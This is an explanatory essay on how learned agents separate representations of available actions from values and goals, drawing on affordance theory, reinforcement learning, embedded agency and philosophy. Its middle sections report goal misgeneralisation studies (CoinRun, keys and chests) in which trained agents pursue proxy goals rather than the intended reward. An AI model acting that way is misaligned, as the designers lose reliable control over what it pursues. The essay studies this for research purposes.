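# How learned agents represent available actions and what counts as useful

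## Affordance, value, goal and what it means to separate them

A learned agent is a computer system that chooses its actions by rules it acquired from data or trial and error, rather than rules a programmer wrote. Examples include game-playing programs, many robots, and language models that run searches or edit files. Such an agent needs to represent which actions are available and which of those are worth taking. Engineers can build an agent that stores the two separately, but many agents mix them in a single set of numbers. The two designs may behave identically.

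The difference matters for predicting or controlling the agent. A robot that stays out of a room because it has no key will probably go in once it finds one, but if it stays out because nothing in the room is useful to it, finding a key won't make it go in. The vocabulary for this distinction predates machine learning and comes from the psychology of perception.

### Affordance and valence

The psychologist James J. Gibson coined the noun "affordance" for what an environment offers an animal, for good or ill. *The Theory of Affordances*, a chapter of his 1979 book on visual perception, gives the example of a seat. A level, flat, rigid surface at knee height affords sitting, but knee height is lower for a child than for an adult. Similarly, a five-inch cube affords grasping to a human hand, but a ten-inch cube does not. An affordance therefore depends on the animal's body as well as the object.

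An affordance does not depend on what the animal needs at the moment. An apple stays edible to someone who is not hungry. Gibson made this point against the Gestalt psychologists, who had tied the meaning of things to the needs of the perceiver. Koffka (1935), in *Principles of Gestalt Psychology*, wrote that to primitive man a fruit says "Eat me" and water says "Drink me". He called this pull a "demand character", and gave the example of a letter box that attracts a person who has a letter to post and leaves everyone else indifferent. Kurt Lewin had a similar concept, translated into English as "valence", of a force that draws the organism towards an object or drives it away. Colombetti (2005), in *Appraising Valence*, quotes a note by Lewin's translators explaining that an object gains or loses valence with the needs of the organism. Gibson replied that the letter box affords posting to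 any letter-writing person in a community with a postal service, whether or not that person has a letter to post.

This is the separability question in its first form. Gibson's answer was that the possibility stays fixed while the attraction comes and goes.

His separation is narrower than it looks, though. He set affordances apart from passing need, but he did not set them apart from benefit and harm: the brink of a cliff affords falling off, and to perceive an affordance was for him to perceive a "value-rich ecological object". For artificial agents a thinner notion is more useful, on which an affordance is simply an action that a situation makes possible for a particular agent. (Reinforcement-learning researchers have since given the word formal definitions of their own.)

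Affordances by themselves also explain very little behaviour, because any situation contains thousands of them. Kiverstein, van Dijk and Rietveld (2019), in *The field and landscape of affordances*, ask why a restaurant guest eats from his own plate and not a stranger's, when both afford eating. They conclude that psychology needs two notions, the shared stock of affordances and the smaller, shifting set that invites a given individual to act. Although the two are distinct, they argue that each shapes the other over time, since what people habitually do (driving down Broadway, say) changes what the street makes possible.

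An agent can also be wrong about its affordances. Gibson describes the "visual cliff", an experiment in which a sturdy sheet of glass extends over a drop. Many crawling infants patted the glass but would not venture onto it, although it would have held them. An adult who walks into a closed glass door makes the opposite error. An agent's option set is the set of actions it represents as available, which may be smaller or larger than the set physically available to it. (In reinforcement learning, "options" instead means multi-step skills.) Authorised actions, those the agent's operator permits, form a third set. An unlocked door affords entry to a robot whether or not the robot's operator permits it to enter.

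### States, actions, reward and value

Reinforcement learning trains an agent with a numerical signal called the reward. Its standard model of a task is the Markov decision process, which the survey *Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) defines by six components: a set of states S, a set of actions A, a transition function T, a reward function R, a distribution over starting states, and a discount γ between 0 and 1. At each step the agent observes a state s and picks an action a. The environment then returns a next state s′, drawn from the probabilities T(s′ | s, a), and a reward R(s, a, s′). "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

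T is defined for every action in every state, so this scheme doesn't mark any action as impossible. If a robot tries to open a locked door, the action is valid and the state stays the same. Some formulations give each state its own list of actions, but someone has to supply that list.

The agent's policy is the rule by which it maps situations to actions. The return from a sequence of rewards r₀, r₁, r₂, … is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, so that later rewards count for less. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a book-length overview, gives an example in which γ = 0.99 and a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if the agent needs 15 steps to reach it and 0.84 if it needs 17. With γ = 0, the agent is myopic and only the immediate reward counts. The Q-value of an action in a state, Q(s, a), is the expected return from taking that action there and following a given policy afterwards. It equals the expected immediate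 reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state under that policy, so it can be computed one step at a time.

A world model is the agent's internal information about which states follow from which actions, that is, its estimate of T. Usage varies, and *Reinforcement Learning* at one point includes the reward function in the world model. Here the world model and the reward function must be kept separate, because otherwise the definition would settle whether an agent's representation of its options includes its goal. The agent often cannot see the whole state. A camera image of a door may match many places in a building, so the option set depends on the agent's guess about which door it is.

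### Why the training reward is not automatically the goal

A goal is an outcome an agent steers towards across varied circumstances. It can't be inferred from the reward function alone, because training only adjusts the policy until it earns high reward in the training situations, and any goal that leads to the same actions in those situations earns the same reward.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, demonstrated this with CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent starts at the left and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent received a reward of 10 for the coin and 0 for everything else. In the training levels the coin was always at the right-hand end. In the test levels they put it in random places, and the agent generally ignored it and ran competently to the end of the level. They call it goal misgeneralisation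 when an agent keeps its skills in new conditions but appears to pursue something other than the reward. They suggest that training tends to produce a substitute goal when that goal is easier to learn than the intended one or brings reward more often.

Placing coins randomly in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved goal generalisation. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the failure and found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level could handle coins placed anywhere. This remedy only works if the designers know which coincidence to remove from the training levels.

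These were small networks in simple games, but the logical gap between reward and goal does not depend on scale. The evidence is behavioural and left some doubt about the goal, because an agent that seems to "move right" might be heading for the tall wall at the end. Langosco and colleagues ran further experiments, which favoured "move right". They also found that the part of the agent that picks actions had learned to head right, while the part that estimates future reward had tied its estimates to a location. So an agent's internal estimate of value need not match what its behaviour steers towards.

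### A robot, a key and a locked door

Suppose a robot is in a corridor, at a locked door. A charging point is behind the door, and the key is across the corridor. The robot has four actions: fetch the key (which also brings it back to the door), open the door, dock at the charging point, and wait. Docking gives a reward of 10 and ends the episode. Everything else gives 0, each action takes one step, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. Assume the robot acts optimally after its first action.

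When the door is open, docking is worth 10. When the robot has the key in its gripper, opening the door is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, because the reward comes one step later. Without the key, fetching it is worth 0.9 × 9 = 8.1. The key itself gives no reward, so all 8.1 is instrumental value.

If the robot tries the door without the key, the attempt fails and uses one step, but the robot can then fetch the key, so the value of trying is 0.9 × 8.1 = 7.29. Waiting also uses one step and has the same value. The two actions therefore have equal Q-values, even though the robot can wait and cannot open the door. If the designer sets γ to 0, the values of fetching the key and opening the door both drop to 0, although what the robot can do has not changed.

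We now vary the key and the payment, and consider only the action "open the door". In the cases without a key, there is no key anywhere in the building.

| Situation | Can the robot open the door? | Q-value of "open the door" |
|---|---|---|
| Key in gripper, docking pays 10 | Yes | 9 |
| No key, docking pays 10 | No | 0 |
| Key in gripper, docking pays nothing | Yes | 0 |
| Worn key that works half the time and otherwise snaps, docking pays 10 | Half the time | 4.5 |
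| Sound key, docking pays 5 | Yes | 4.5 |

A value of zero for "open the door" can mean that the agent cannot open the door or that opening it brings no reward. Nonzero values are ambiguous too. In this example, the value of trying the door is the chance of success times the discounted reward, and someone who sees only the product cannot recover either factor. Comparing values under several different rewards reduces the ambiguity. If the value stays at zero whichever object in the room carries the reward, the better explanation is that the agent cannot open the door.

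The goal is distinct from both affordance and value. Suppose the charging point was always behind the locked door in training. One robot might learn to head for charging points and another to head for the room beyond the door, and their training records would be the same. Then someone moves the charging point into the corridor, beside the robot, and gives the robot the key. Docking at once is worth 10. Opening the door first and docking on the next step is worth 9, as before, and the door is as easy to open as it was. The first robot docks. The second opens the door and drives through without docking, although docking was the only thing rewarded in training.

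An agent can also mistake a means for the goal. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent in mazes where it needed keys to open chests and earned reward only for opening chests. The training mazes held twice as many chests as keys. When the experimenters reversed the ratio, the agent routinely gathered all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the surplus keys were useless. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) uses a similar environment and sorts its levels by whether they can expose this error. An agent that values keys for their own sake behaves much like one that values only chests when there are 3 keys and 10 chests, but it usually makes long detours when there are 10 keys and 3 chests.

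### Three senses of "separable"

"Can the representation of options be separated from goals?" is really several questions, and people who disagree about the answer are often answering different ones. ("Believes" and "wants" serve below as shorthand, for the information that governs an agent's predictions and for its goal.)

Options and goals are separable in information if an observer can work out what the agent believes about its options even when what it wants remains ambiguous, or the reverse. To test this, the observer lists the combinations of option set and goal that would have produced the observed behaviour or Q-values. If all of them share the same option set, or the same goal, the observer has identified that part. At least two combinations fit the Q-value of 4.5 in the table, and they differ in both option set and goal. More observations may help if they come from situations in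 which the remaining combinations would lead to different actions. The problem is familiar from inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer a reward function from behaviour, because the true reward can be impossible to identify.

Separability by intervention means that someone can change one of the two inside the agent while the other stays intact. Two versions of the robot could move in exactly the same way but differ in what they store. One stores a transition function and a reward function and recalculates its Q-values at each step. If an engineer edits the transition function so that the key no longer fits, the value of opening the door falls from 9 to 0, but the robot will still head for any other charging point it can reach. The other version stores only the finished Q-values. If the engineer overwrites the 9 with a 0, the robot will leave the door alone, but there is no fact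 about whether the edit removed a belief or a want. To test a real agent, one makes the edit and then measures whether the intended half changed and whether the other half stayed intact. A trained neural network may lie anywhere between these extremes, and its designers usually cannot tell where from the architecture. Even a goal-conditioned policy, which receives a goal as an input alongside the state, may have learned to rely on something other than that input.

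Separability in generalisation means that when conditions change, either the agent's competence or its direction changes or fails while the other persists. In CoinRun, the agent's grasp of what it could do carried over to the new levels, but its pursuit of the coin did not. The opposite could happen if a sliding door were fitted and the robot still headed for the charging point but kept trying to turn a handle that was no longer there. The test is to alter the environment, without intervening inside the agent, and score competence and direction separately. Langosco and colleagues did this by counting agents that died or got stuck separately from agents that reached the end of the level without the coin.

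An answer in one sense does not settle the others. The CoinRun result leaves open whether any part of the network holds the goal in a form that an engineer could edit. In the robot that stores its two functions separately, an engineer can change either function, but a bystander who sees only the robot's movements may not know why it avoids a door.

### Probes and steering

To test for separability by intervening in a neural network, researchers need a way to find and alter what the network represents. For each input, every layer of the network produces a list of numbers called activations. A probe is a simple classifier, often a weighted sum of the activations with a threshold, trained to read one piece of information from them. In the robot example, a researcher would record activations while the robot faces many different doors, label each record "locked" or "unlocked", fit the probe to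 some of the records and test it on the rest. If the probe does well in that test, the activations carry information about whether the door is locked.

A probe can read information from a network's activations that the network itself does not use, because the researcher trains the probe to predict a label and it will use anything that correlates with that label. Suppose a red lamp burns above every locked door. If the lamp's colour survives into the later layers, the probe can use it to predict "locked" with high accuracy, even when the part of the network that picks actions does not use it. A simple probe, a held-out test set and doors without lamps all guard against some of this, but none of them shows what the rest of the network does with the information.

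Steering tests more directly whether the network uses a representation. The researcher changes the activations while the network runs, typically by adding a fixed list of numbers that corresponds to "unlocked", and watches what the robot does. If it now tries doors that it used to pass by, the change had a causal effect. A null result is weaker evidence, since the network may hold the same information in several places and the researcher altered only one. A positive result can also mislead, because a large enough change can put the network in a state that no real input would produce, and the robot may then try doors for reasons unrelated to locks. Steering may also have increased the value the robot assigns to whatever is behind the doors. To tell whether it changed that value or the robot's representation of the lock, the researcher also has to steer the robot in front of an unlocked door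 to an empty room and see whether it still passes by.

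## Where an agent's list of options comes from

The robot at the locked door had four actions because the example listed four. Its designer could instead have listed thousands of possible motor currents, or just "go through the door" and "stay in the corridor". The choice of list changes the problem the robot has to solve, even though the corridor stays the same. Nobody can write down a transition function or a Q-value without first choosing a list.

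An agent is sometimes given a list of options, such as a restaurant menu, but in many situations it has to come up with its own. Someone who has just missed a train, for example, has to work out what to do with the next hour. Whether an agent's options can be separated from its goals depends partly on whether those goals influence how the list is produced.

### "Could" as a label in a search

In *Possibility and Could-ness*, Yudkowsky (2008) explains options by describing how a simple planning program works. Anyone can check that there are three apples on a table, but he finds no arrangement of matter that makes it true that there *could* be four. He concludes that possibility belongs to an agent's map of the world, not to the world itself.

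Yudkowsky's planner receives a start state, a goal state and a set of actions that turn one state into another. In forward chaining, it keeps a growing collection of states that it has found a way to reach. For our robot, the start state is "no key, door shut". Fetching the key leads to "key in gripper, door shut", so the planner labels that state "reachable". Opening the door from there leads to "door open", and docking then leads to "docked". The planner labels each of these states reachable in turn, and once it has labelled the goal, it has a plan. On Yudkowsky's account, "I could dock" means that the agent has found a chain of actions that would end in docking if it carried them out. The basic actions need no chain, because the planner has to treat them as available from the outset for the search to begin.

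This account of "could" is compatible with determinism. A deterministic planner will output only one plan, but it has to work out the consequences of other plans to find that one. A man can therefore truthfully say that he could step off a cliff if he wanted to, even though the state of his brain guarantees that he won't want to.

Whether an agent labels an option correctly depends on its information and reasoning. Yudkowsky gives the example of covering a board of 24 squares with 12 dominoes. If the squares are coloured so that every domino must cover one grey and one yellow square, a board with unequal numbers of the two colours can't be covered. Unless a planner notices this and immediately rules out covering the board, it may keep trying arrangements for a long time, with an impossible result still among its candidates.

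In an exhaustive forward search, the label is independent of the goal because it depends only on the start state and the actions. But a practical search stops when it reaches the goal or runs out of time, so the position of the goal affects which states receive a label. Backward chaining depends on the goal even more, since it starts there and collects the states from which the agent knows how to reach it. A robot that plans backwards from the charging point may never consider a side room that leads nowhere. The list of options it considers at a given moment depends heavily on its goal, even though its knowledge of what each action does may not depend on the goal at all.

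Yudkowsky offers this as an explanation of the human sense of free will, and he supports it with an analysis of algorithms rather than experiments. The explanation assumes that a planner can suppose it takes each action in turn and work out what would follow, which is surprisingly hard for an agent that can reason about itself.

### Supposing an action that the agent won't take

Demski and Garrabrant, in *Embedded Agency* (2019), point out that decision theory usually tells an agent to pick the action *a* that maximises some function f(*a*). This assumes that outcomes are a function of the action, as they are for a player outside a video game. A real agent is part of the world it reasons about. If it knows its own program well enough, it may know what it is going to do, which makes it unclear what "if I did something else" means. If the agent is certain that it won't take action A, the standard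 formula for the probability of outcome B given A, P(B and A) / P(A), gives 0/0, which is undefined.

The main example is the five-and-ten problem. An agent may take a $5 note or a $10 note and cares only about money. It knows its own program and the program of its small universe, which pays out whatever the agent takes. The agent spends a long time looking for a proof of a statement of the form "if I take the 5, I get x, and if I take the 10, I get y". If it finds one in which x is greater than y, it takes the 5. Otherwise it takes the 10. Given enough search time, the agent always finds such a proof and takes the 5, although one would expect no such statement to be provable.

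The reason is Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic. If a system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can prove P itself. In symbols, this is □(□P → P) → □P, where □ means "it is provable that". Let P be the statement "if I take the 5, I get 5, and if I take the 10, I get 0".

1. Suppose P is provable. Then the agent's search will find the proof.
2. Since 5 is greater than 0, the agent's program makes it take the 5.
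3. The universe pays 5, so the first half of P is true.
4. The agent does not take the 10. In formal logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true, so "if I take the 10, I get 0" is true as well.
5. So if P is provable, P is true. The agent can work through these steps itself by reading the two programs.
6. By Löb's theorem, P is provable. The agent finds the proof and takes the 5.

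The agent rejects the $10 because it can prove that taking the $10 would get it nothing, and it can prove this only because it rejects the $10. Demski and Garrabrant call such a proof spurious. Further thought doesn't help the agent, since the proof contains no error.

The failure can also occur without the example's lopsided design, in which 10 is the default and 5 requires a proof. Demski and Garrabrant consider an agent that looks for any proof about what its actions lead to, shortest first, and takes the better action. In the simple universe, it takes the 10 because the straightforward proof is very short. But if we replace the universe's program with a complicated one that behaves identically, the straightforward proof grows longer while the spurious one hardly does, and the agent again makes the wrong choice.

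Adding uncertainty often fails too. An agent that is 95% sure it faces the five-and-ten problem can run the same argument within that 95%. And an agent that always turns left, and thinks it would turn right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits, will expect a right turn to be disastrous because of the damage, whatever lies to the right. A better remedy, called epsilon-exploration, is to make the agent take each action occasionally, at moments it cannot predict, so that it learns from experience what each one does. This works in many cases, but it shows what happens when an agent acts out of character, which may differ from what happens when it does the same thing routinely. For example, an interviewer who can read a guard's character may overlook a single freak theft, but won't hire a guard who steals by policy.

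Other proposals change how the agent responds to proofs or which logic it uses. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) describes an agent that is willing to defy any proof that it will take a particular action, which stops such a proof from making itself true. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) argues that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent once agents can reason about themselves, and constructs two replacements that avoid Löb's theorem.

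Demski and Garrabrant use the choice between banknotes to show that nobody can yet say precisely what an agent does when it considers an action it won't take. They don't predict that intelligent machines will get such a choice wrong. Learned agents seldom search for proofs, but they can have a milder version of the same problem. A robot that has learned to expect a door to be locked stops trying it, and then gets no evidence that someone has since unlocked it. In both cases the agent's estimate of an option depends on its own habits of choice, so changing what the agent tends to choose may also change what it believes about its options.

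### What an agent knows about what it can do

A planner also needs a list of basic actions, and that list could be wrong. *The Mystery of Agency*, by the philosopher Schwarz, starts from a puzzle about advice. What someone ought to do given what she knows should depend only on her information, and it should also be something she can do. Together, these two requirements imply that her information always determines what she can do, which seems plainly false.

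Schwarz tests this on a case from Frank Jackson. Jill, a doctor, can give her patient drug A, which relieves his skin complaint, or drug B or C, one of which cures it while the other kills him. She can't tell which is which, so she should give drug A. Suppose someone has secretly put the lethal drug into drug A's packet. Jill thinks she can give drug A, but she can't. Schwarz would redescribe her option as "give the drug in A's packet". But the packet might be empty, or she might have a seizure before she opens it. Allowing for each such possibility makes the description more cautious, until her option is only something like *trying* to open the packet.

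A second reason to choose descriptions carefully is that an option must be something the agent can select without further information. Jill knows she can cure the patient, because one of the drugs in front of her would do it. If "cure the patient" were on her list, it would rank above every other option, but she would not know how to carry it out.

Schwarz's solution is a robot that chooses from a list of primitive commands, X₁, X₂, X₃ and so on, and separately stores information about what each is likely to do. X₂ usually raises the left arm, but if something blocks the arm, X₂ pushes against it. The robot can learn these associations by trial and error. If it chose instead among movements such as "raise left arm", each tied to an electrical signal, the design would fail when the robot stood beside a wall, because the same signal would then press the arm against the wall, which may be a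 good or a terrible idea. With primitive commands, the robot can be certain that X₂ is available even when it is uncertain what X₂ will do.

The design also keeps the robot from reasoning backwards from a choice to its causes. For example, Jack can get to town by a £2 bus or a £2,000 limousine. He would hire the limousine only if he were immensely rich, so hiring it would be evidence that he is rich, but that would be an absurd reason to hire it. Schwarz suggests leaving the causes of each command out of the robot's store of information, so that the robot treats its commands as interventions from outside. He admits that this is a useful fiction, because the commands do have causes.

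In this design, an option set has two layers. The bottom layer is the set of commands the agent can issue, which its wiring fixes regardless of its goals. The top layer consists of beliefs about what those commands would achieve in the current situation, and it includes everything people would ordinarily call an option, such as opening a door. A trained network that outputs motor signals has a similar bottom layer, but it may not store its beliefs separately from its values.

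Schwarz also doubts that an agent can learn what it is able to do by perceiving an affordance. A patient who wakes from surgery unsure whether she can move her arms will see the same graspable doorknob whether or not the operation worked, so seeing the knob shouldn't change her confidence. Her confidence should change in response to past success and failure instead.

Even in people, it can be hard to tell whether an option is missing or just has a very low value. Many philosophers hold that someone with a severe fear of spiders is unable to try to touch one. Schwarz thinks the person is able to try, and that the fear only gives the option a very low value. The two descriptions predict different behaviour only when someone offers a large enough reward for touching the spider.

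### Where the agent ends

What counts as an action also depends on which parts of the world count as the agent. A Cartesian frame makes this dependence explicit. It consists of a set A of ways the agent can choose to be, a set E of ways its environment can be, a set W of possible worlds, and a function that returns one world for each pair from A and E. If A and E are small, one can write the frame as a table with the agent's options as rows and the environment's as columns.

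| | Lock off | Lock on |
|---|---|---|
| **Robot turns handle** | Door opens | Handle turns, door stays shut |
| **Robot waits** | Door stays shut, lock off | Door stays shut, lock on |

The agent can *ensure* a property of the world if some row has that property in every column, and can *prevent* it if some row lacks it in every column. It *controls* a property if it can do both. The robot controls whether the handle turns. By waiting, it can prevent the door from opening, but it cannot ensure that the door opens, because the lock may be on.

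Now suppose the lock is electronic and the robot's computer operates it. If we count the lock as part of the agent, the table has four rows (turn or wait, with the lock on or off) and one column. The agent can now ensure that the door opens, even though we have only moved the line between agent and environment and changed nothing in the building.

Information enlarges the option set in a similar way. If the lock belongs to the environment but the robot can see its state before acting, the robot gains two rows, "turn the handle only if the lock is off" and "turn the handle only if the lock is on". It can then ensure that it turns the handle exactly when doing so will work, which neither original row ensures. But if we add a column in which someone scrapped the robot before it started, the robot no longer controls anything, because it cannot prevent any property that holds in that world or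 ensure any property that fails there.

A Cartesian frame contains no utilities and does not predict what the agent will choose, so it keeps options separate from goals. But someone has to draw the boundary between agent and environment, and *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) argues that the facts about a system do not determine where that boundary goes. The paper defines an agent as a system that has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts what it does in pursuit of that goal. It argues that each part of this definition depends on a commitment an observer has to make first, and it calls the set of commitments a reference frame.

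The boundary between agent and environment bears most directly on options. Abel and colleagues cite a result by Nan Jiang that a reinforcement-learning agent's optimal policy can change depending on where this boundary is drawn. The agent could be a whole neural network together with its random-number generator, or only the network's last few layers. The choice affects what it means to intervene on an option set. If early layers compute whether a door is locked, and an engineer alters their output, she has changed the agent's belief if the agent is the whole network, but its input if the agent is only the last few layers.

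The goal raises a different difficulty, because almost any behaviour fits some goal. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20°C behaves like a device whose goal is 20°C. In inverse reinforcement learning, a reward of zero everywhere is consistent with whatever an agent does, so an observer needs a further principle, such as a preference for simple explanations, to pick out a meaningful goal. Similarly, one can call a fixed policy adaptive because its output varies with its input, or non-adaptive because it always responds to the same input in the same way.

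Abel and colleagues present a philosophical argument and leave a formal definition of reference frames to later work. Their claim that the choice of frame is arbitrary is the most doubtful step. They mention that one might prefer the frames that predict best, and for a robot with a gripper and a battery, some boundaries are more useful than others. Even so, the frame must stay the same throughout an argument. Someone who counts the lock as part of the agent when listing the agent's options, but as part of the environment when inferring its goal, will make a mistake.

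An agent can also value the options themselves. Agents are usually described as valuing states of the world, such as having more paperclips, but a utility function can equally be defined over an agent's observations, internal states or actions. For example, a machine with no sensors or memory could assign a utility of 1 to twitching, whatever the result, and 0 to everything else. Similarly, a robot that valued turning door handles for its own sake would keep turning them after an engineer corrected its belief about what lies behind the doors. How such an agent divides its behaviour into distinct acts is part of what it values.

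### Values in the way an agent divides possibilities

In *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, the philosopher Aronowitz (2024) makes the stronger claim that an agent's values can reside in how it divides up its possibilities, even when it values only outcomes. Her example is Masha, who grew up in an observant Jewish household and later became an atheist. Masha no longer believes or feels that mixing meat and dairy matters, but she still asks herself "meat or dairy?" when she plans lunch, and she still counts her days from sunset. Asking "meat or dairy?" can lead her to a different lunch than asking "spicy or not?" would. Aronowitz concludes that Masha still values part of her former life in one sense, although in another sense she has left it behind.

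She calls such a division a state space. It groups an agent's acts and circumstances into units coarse enough to plan with. Two people can play the same match of noughts and crosses with different state spaces. An experienced player might track the board and the overall score, because people take more risks when they are ahead, while a novice might track the board and her opponent's face. Someone can also have a concept without using it to plan. For example, she may know what jai alai is but never consider whether to play it tomorrow.

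Aronowitz argues against what she calls the simple reward theory. On that view, to value something is to experience reward in the presence of states linked to its existence or well-being, and the state space is only the stage on which this happens. The theory has a good case in its favour, which she sets out herself. Suppose that an engineer is designing an agent to escape from hedge mazes quickly. She fixes the reward and the range of mazes, and then looks for the best state space. Let c be a candidate, U(π_c) the expected utility of acting on the best plan made with it, and C(c) the cost of computing with it. The value of the representation is

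VOR(c) = U(π_c) − C(c),

and the engineer picks the c for which this is highest. A flat grid of 100 by 100 squares might beat a detailed three-dimensional model, because it supports nearly the same plans at a fraction of the cost.

A state space obtained this way carries information about the agent's values. An agent that trims the hedges has to represent their height, an agent that clears obstacles has to represent their weight, and an agent that only walks through needs little more than a floor plan. An observer who saw the three state spaces could guess which agent had which job. But the reward came first and, together with the mazes and the amount of computation required, it explains everything about the state space that can be explained, whereas several different rewards might have led to the same state space. Aronowitz accepts that here the state space merely reflects the agent's values.

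She argues that people are different, because the way they divide possibilities does not follow from what they currently find rewarding. Much of her evidence comes from psychological research on how people break up a continuous scene into events. Nearly everyone draws some of the same boundaries, such as the one between being indoors and being outdoors. Others vary with language. French tends to use a new verb when a moving person changes direction, while German often does not. When Gerwien and von Stutterheim asked people to watch videos and press a key at the start of each new event, only the French speakers marked the changes of direction. Other boundaries come from a person's own history, as Masha's do. There is also a practical reason to expect a mismatch between how an agent divides possibilities and what it values. An agent that rebuilt its state space whenever its values shifted would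 have to keep translating its old knowledge into new terms, which would take a lot of work, and a mistake could feed back into its values.

The state space has identifiable causes other than current reward, and Aronowitz holds that it is also evidence of what a person values. She infers that values are partly located in the state space itself. This changes what counts as a mistake. Her character Hamza always picks the option that is best for birds. When buying windows, he compares single-pane with double-pane, although he knows that a visible coating matters much more to birds. On the simple theory, he cares fully about birds but has framed the choice badly. On Aronowitz's theory, he is ambivalent, and he could become consistent either by reframing his choices or by caring less about birds.

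She exempts ideal agents. In Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, the desirability of an act is the probability-weighted average of the desirabilities of the more specific ways it could turn out, so the value of the act comes out the same however one divides them. Take the worn key that works half the time, which made opening the door worth 4.5. Suppose that half the doors are red, and that the key works on 60% of red doors and 40% of blue ones. A robot that doesn't know the colour of its door can divide the possibilities by colour. It then gets 0.6 × 9 = 5.4 for red and 0.4 × 9 = 3.6 for blue, and the average is 4.5 again. An agent with unlimited computing power could consider every act under every description in this way. Aronowitz's argument depends on the shortcuts that limited agents take. (It also leaves room for other ideal theories, since Leonard Savage's decision theory lacks this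 invariance.)

The argument is weakest where it moves from "not derived from reward" to "part of what the agent values". The French and German speakers show that language shapes how people divide events, but it would be odd to say that French speakers *value* changes of direction. Masha's question does seem to carry a value, but Masha is invented, and Aronowitz knows of no attempt to test whether abandoned values survive in people's state spaces. Aronowitz is also unsure how intuitive her own verdicts are. A defender of the simple theory can reply that Masha has a leftover habit of thought, which can influence what she eats without being something she cares about.

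### Whether the argument applies to trained networks

Aronowitz gives conditions under which a state space is more than a reflection of reward, and one can apply them to artificial agents. The state space must substantially limit what the agent could be valuing. An identifiable source other than the reward must also explain a good part of the state space, both when it first forms and throughout later learning.

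A programmer who represents a video game as a grid of pixels chooses the state space independently of the reward, but the grid shows almost nothing about what the agent values, so it fails the first condition. A network that learns its own divisions from scratch under a single reward probably fails the second. In training, the CoinRun agent had little need to distinguish "reaching the coin" from "reaching the end". If it merged the two, the reward and the training levels together explain why. Such a network resembles the maze-walker, except that its divisions reflect the reward and the situations in which it earned that reward, and its goal may differ from both.

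Masha's closest counterpart is a network that learns under one objective and then under another. Suppose a warehouse robot learns to keep food and chemicals on separate shelves, and engineers later retrain it with a reward that ignores the difference. The old division may survive retraining because the new reward doesn't penalise it. Language models also fit this pattern, because they first learn to predict human text and are then trained for other purposes. Many of their divisions therefore probably come from the people who wrote the text. They plausibly meet the second condition for this reason, but it doesn't show that they meet the first.

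Researchers could settle part of the question by probing the retrained robot for the distinction between food and chemicals, and comparing it with a robot that had only ever received the second reward. If only the retrained robot had the distinction, they would suppress it and see whether the robot's choices changed. A change would show that the earlier objective still influenced behaviour through the way the robot divides its options, even after the reward was replaced. Philosophers could still disagree about whether to call this influence a value.

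### How people come up with options

Psychologists have mostly studied how people choose from a list of options that the experimenter supplies. In *Why we should talk about option generation in decision-making research*, Kalis, Kaiser and Mojzisch (2013) ask how people produce the list themselves. They define an option as a mental representation of an action that someone treats as a candidate for goal-directed action, whether or not the action is feasible.

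Kalis and colleagues also argue, from conceptual analysis rather than experiment, that options usually come to mind with an "evaluative load", meaning that some evaluation has taken place before deliberate comparison begins. Someone deciding how to spend the afternoon doesn't start by considering standing on her head, buying seven tins of tomatoes, and buying eight. This may be because past rewards have made certain actions come to mind more easily. An option still differs from a goal, since someone can consider cosmetic surgery as a way to lose weight without intending to have it. Morris and colleagues (2021) go further, arguing that one kind of value governs which options come to mind and a different kind governs which of them a person chooses. If that is right, "the value of an option" refers to two quantities in people, and one can change without the other.

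For physical movements, there may be no separate stage that lists the options. The neuroscientist Paul Cisek's affordance competition hypothesis holds that the brain prepares several possible actions at once (described in Rounis and Humphreys, 2015, *Limb apraxia and the "affordance competition hypothesis"*). These actions inhibit one another, while signals about goals and rules favour some over others, until one wins. On this account, the same networks of brain regions identify the possible movements and select among them. In the traditional picture, by contrast, perception first builds a model of the world, a decision follows, and the motor system then carries it out.

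Rounis and Humphreys support the hypothesis with cases of brain damage. One patient had to pick up a cup with the hand on the same side as the cup. When the cup was on her left with its handle pointing right, she tended to grasp it with her right hand. She did so less often when the cup was upside down with its handle in the same place, which suggests that the cup's familiar use had some influence. Another patient could not mime using an object with his right hand when he saw it, but could when he heard its name. One explanation is that seeing the object evoked several actions for that hand at once, and he had trouble selecting among them.

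In a third study, experimenters told patients to put a saucer on a cup. The patients could repeat the instruction but mistakenly put the cup on the saucer. They evidently remembered the instruction while a more familiar action outcompeted the one they had been told to do. This evidence comes from a few patients with brain damage, and Rounis and Humphreys present the hypothesis as a framework for further work on movement disorders. The hypothesis also leaves the separability question partly open, because an experimenter might be able to alter two kinds of information separately even if a single network of brain regions carries both.

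## Models that learn which actions are feasible

Yudkowsky's planner gets its list of actions from a programmer. Engineers can also train a network to predict, from experience, which actions will work in the current situation. The network learns from examples of actions that worked and actions that didn't, so someone has to decide what counts as working. Designers have decided this in several ways, and their choice affects how much the agent's predicted options depend on its task.

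### Intents and affordance sets

In a standard Markov decision process, every action is available in every state. Khetarpal, Ahmed and colleagues (2020), in *What can I do here?*, propose a way to rule some of them out. They give each action an intent, which is the result that the action ought to have. Formally, the intent of action a is a function I_a that takes a state s and returns a probability distribution over next states. The transition function T(· | s, a) gives the distribution that the action really produces. The action satisfies its intent in state s to degree ε if

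d(I_a(s), T(· | s, a)) ≤ ε.

Here d is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. The affordance set contains only pairs (s, a) in which the action satisfies its intent to degree ε. If ε is 1, every pair qualifies, and if ε is very small, the set may be empty.

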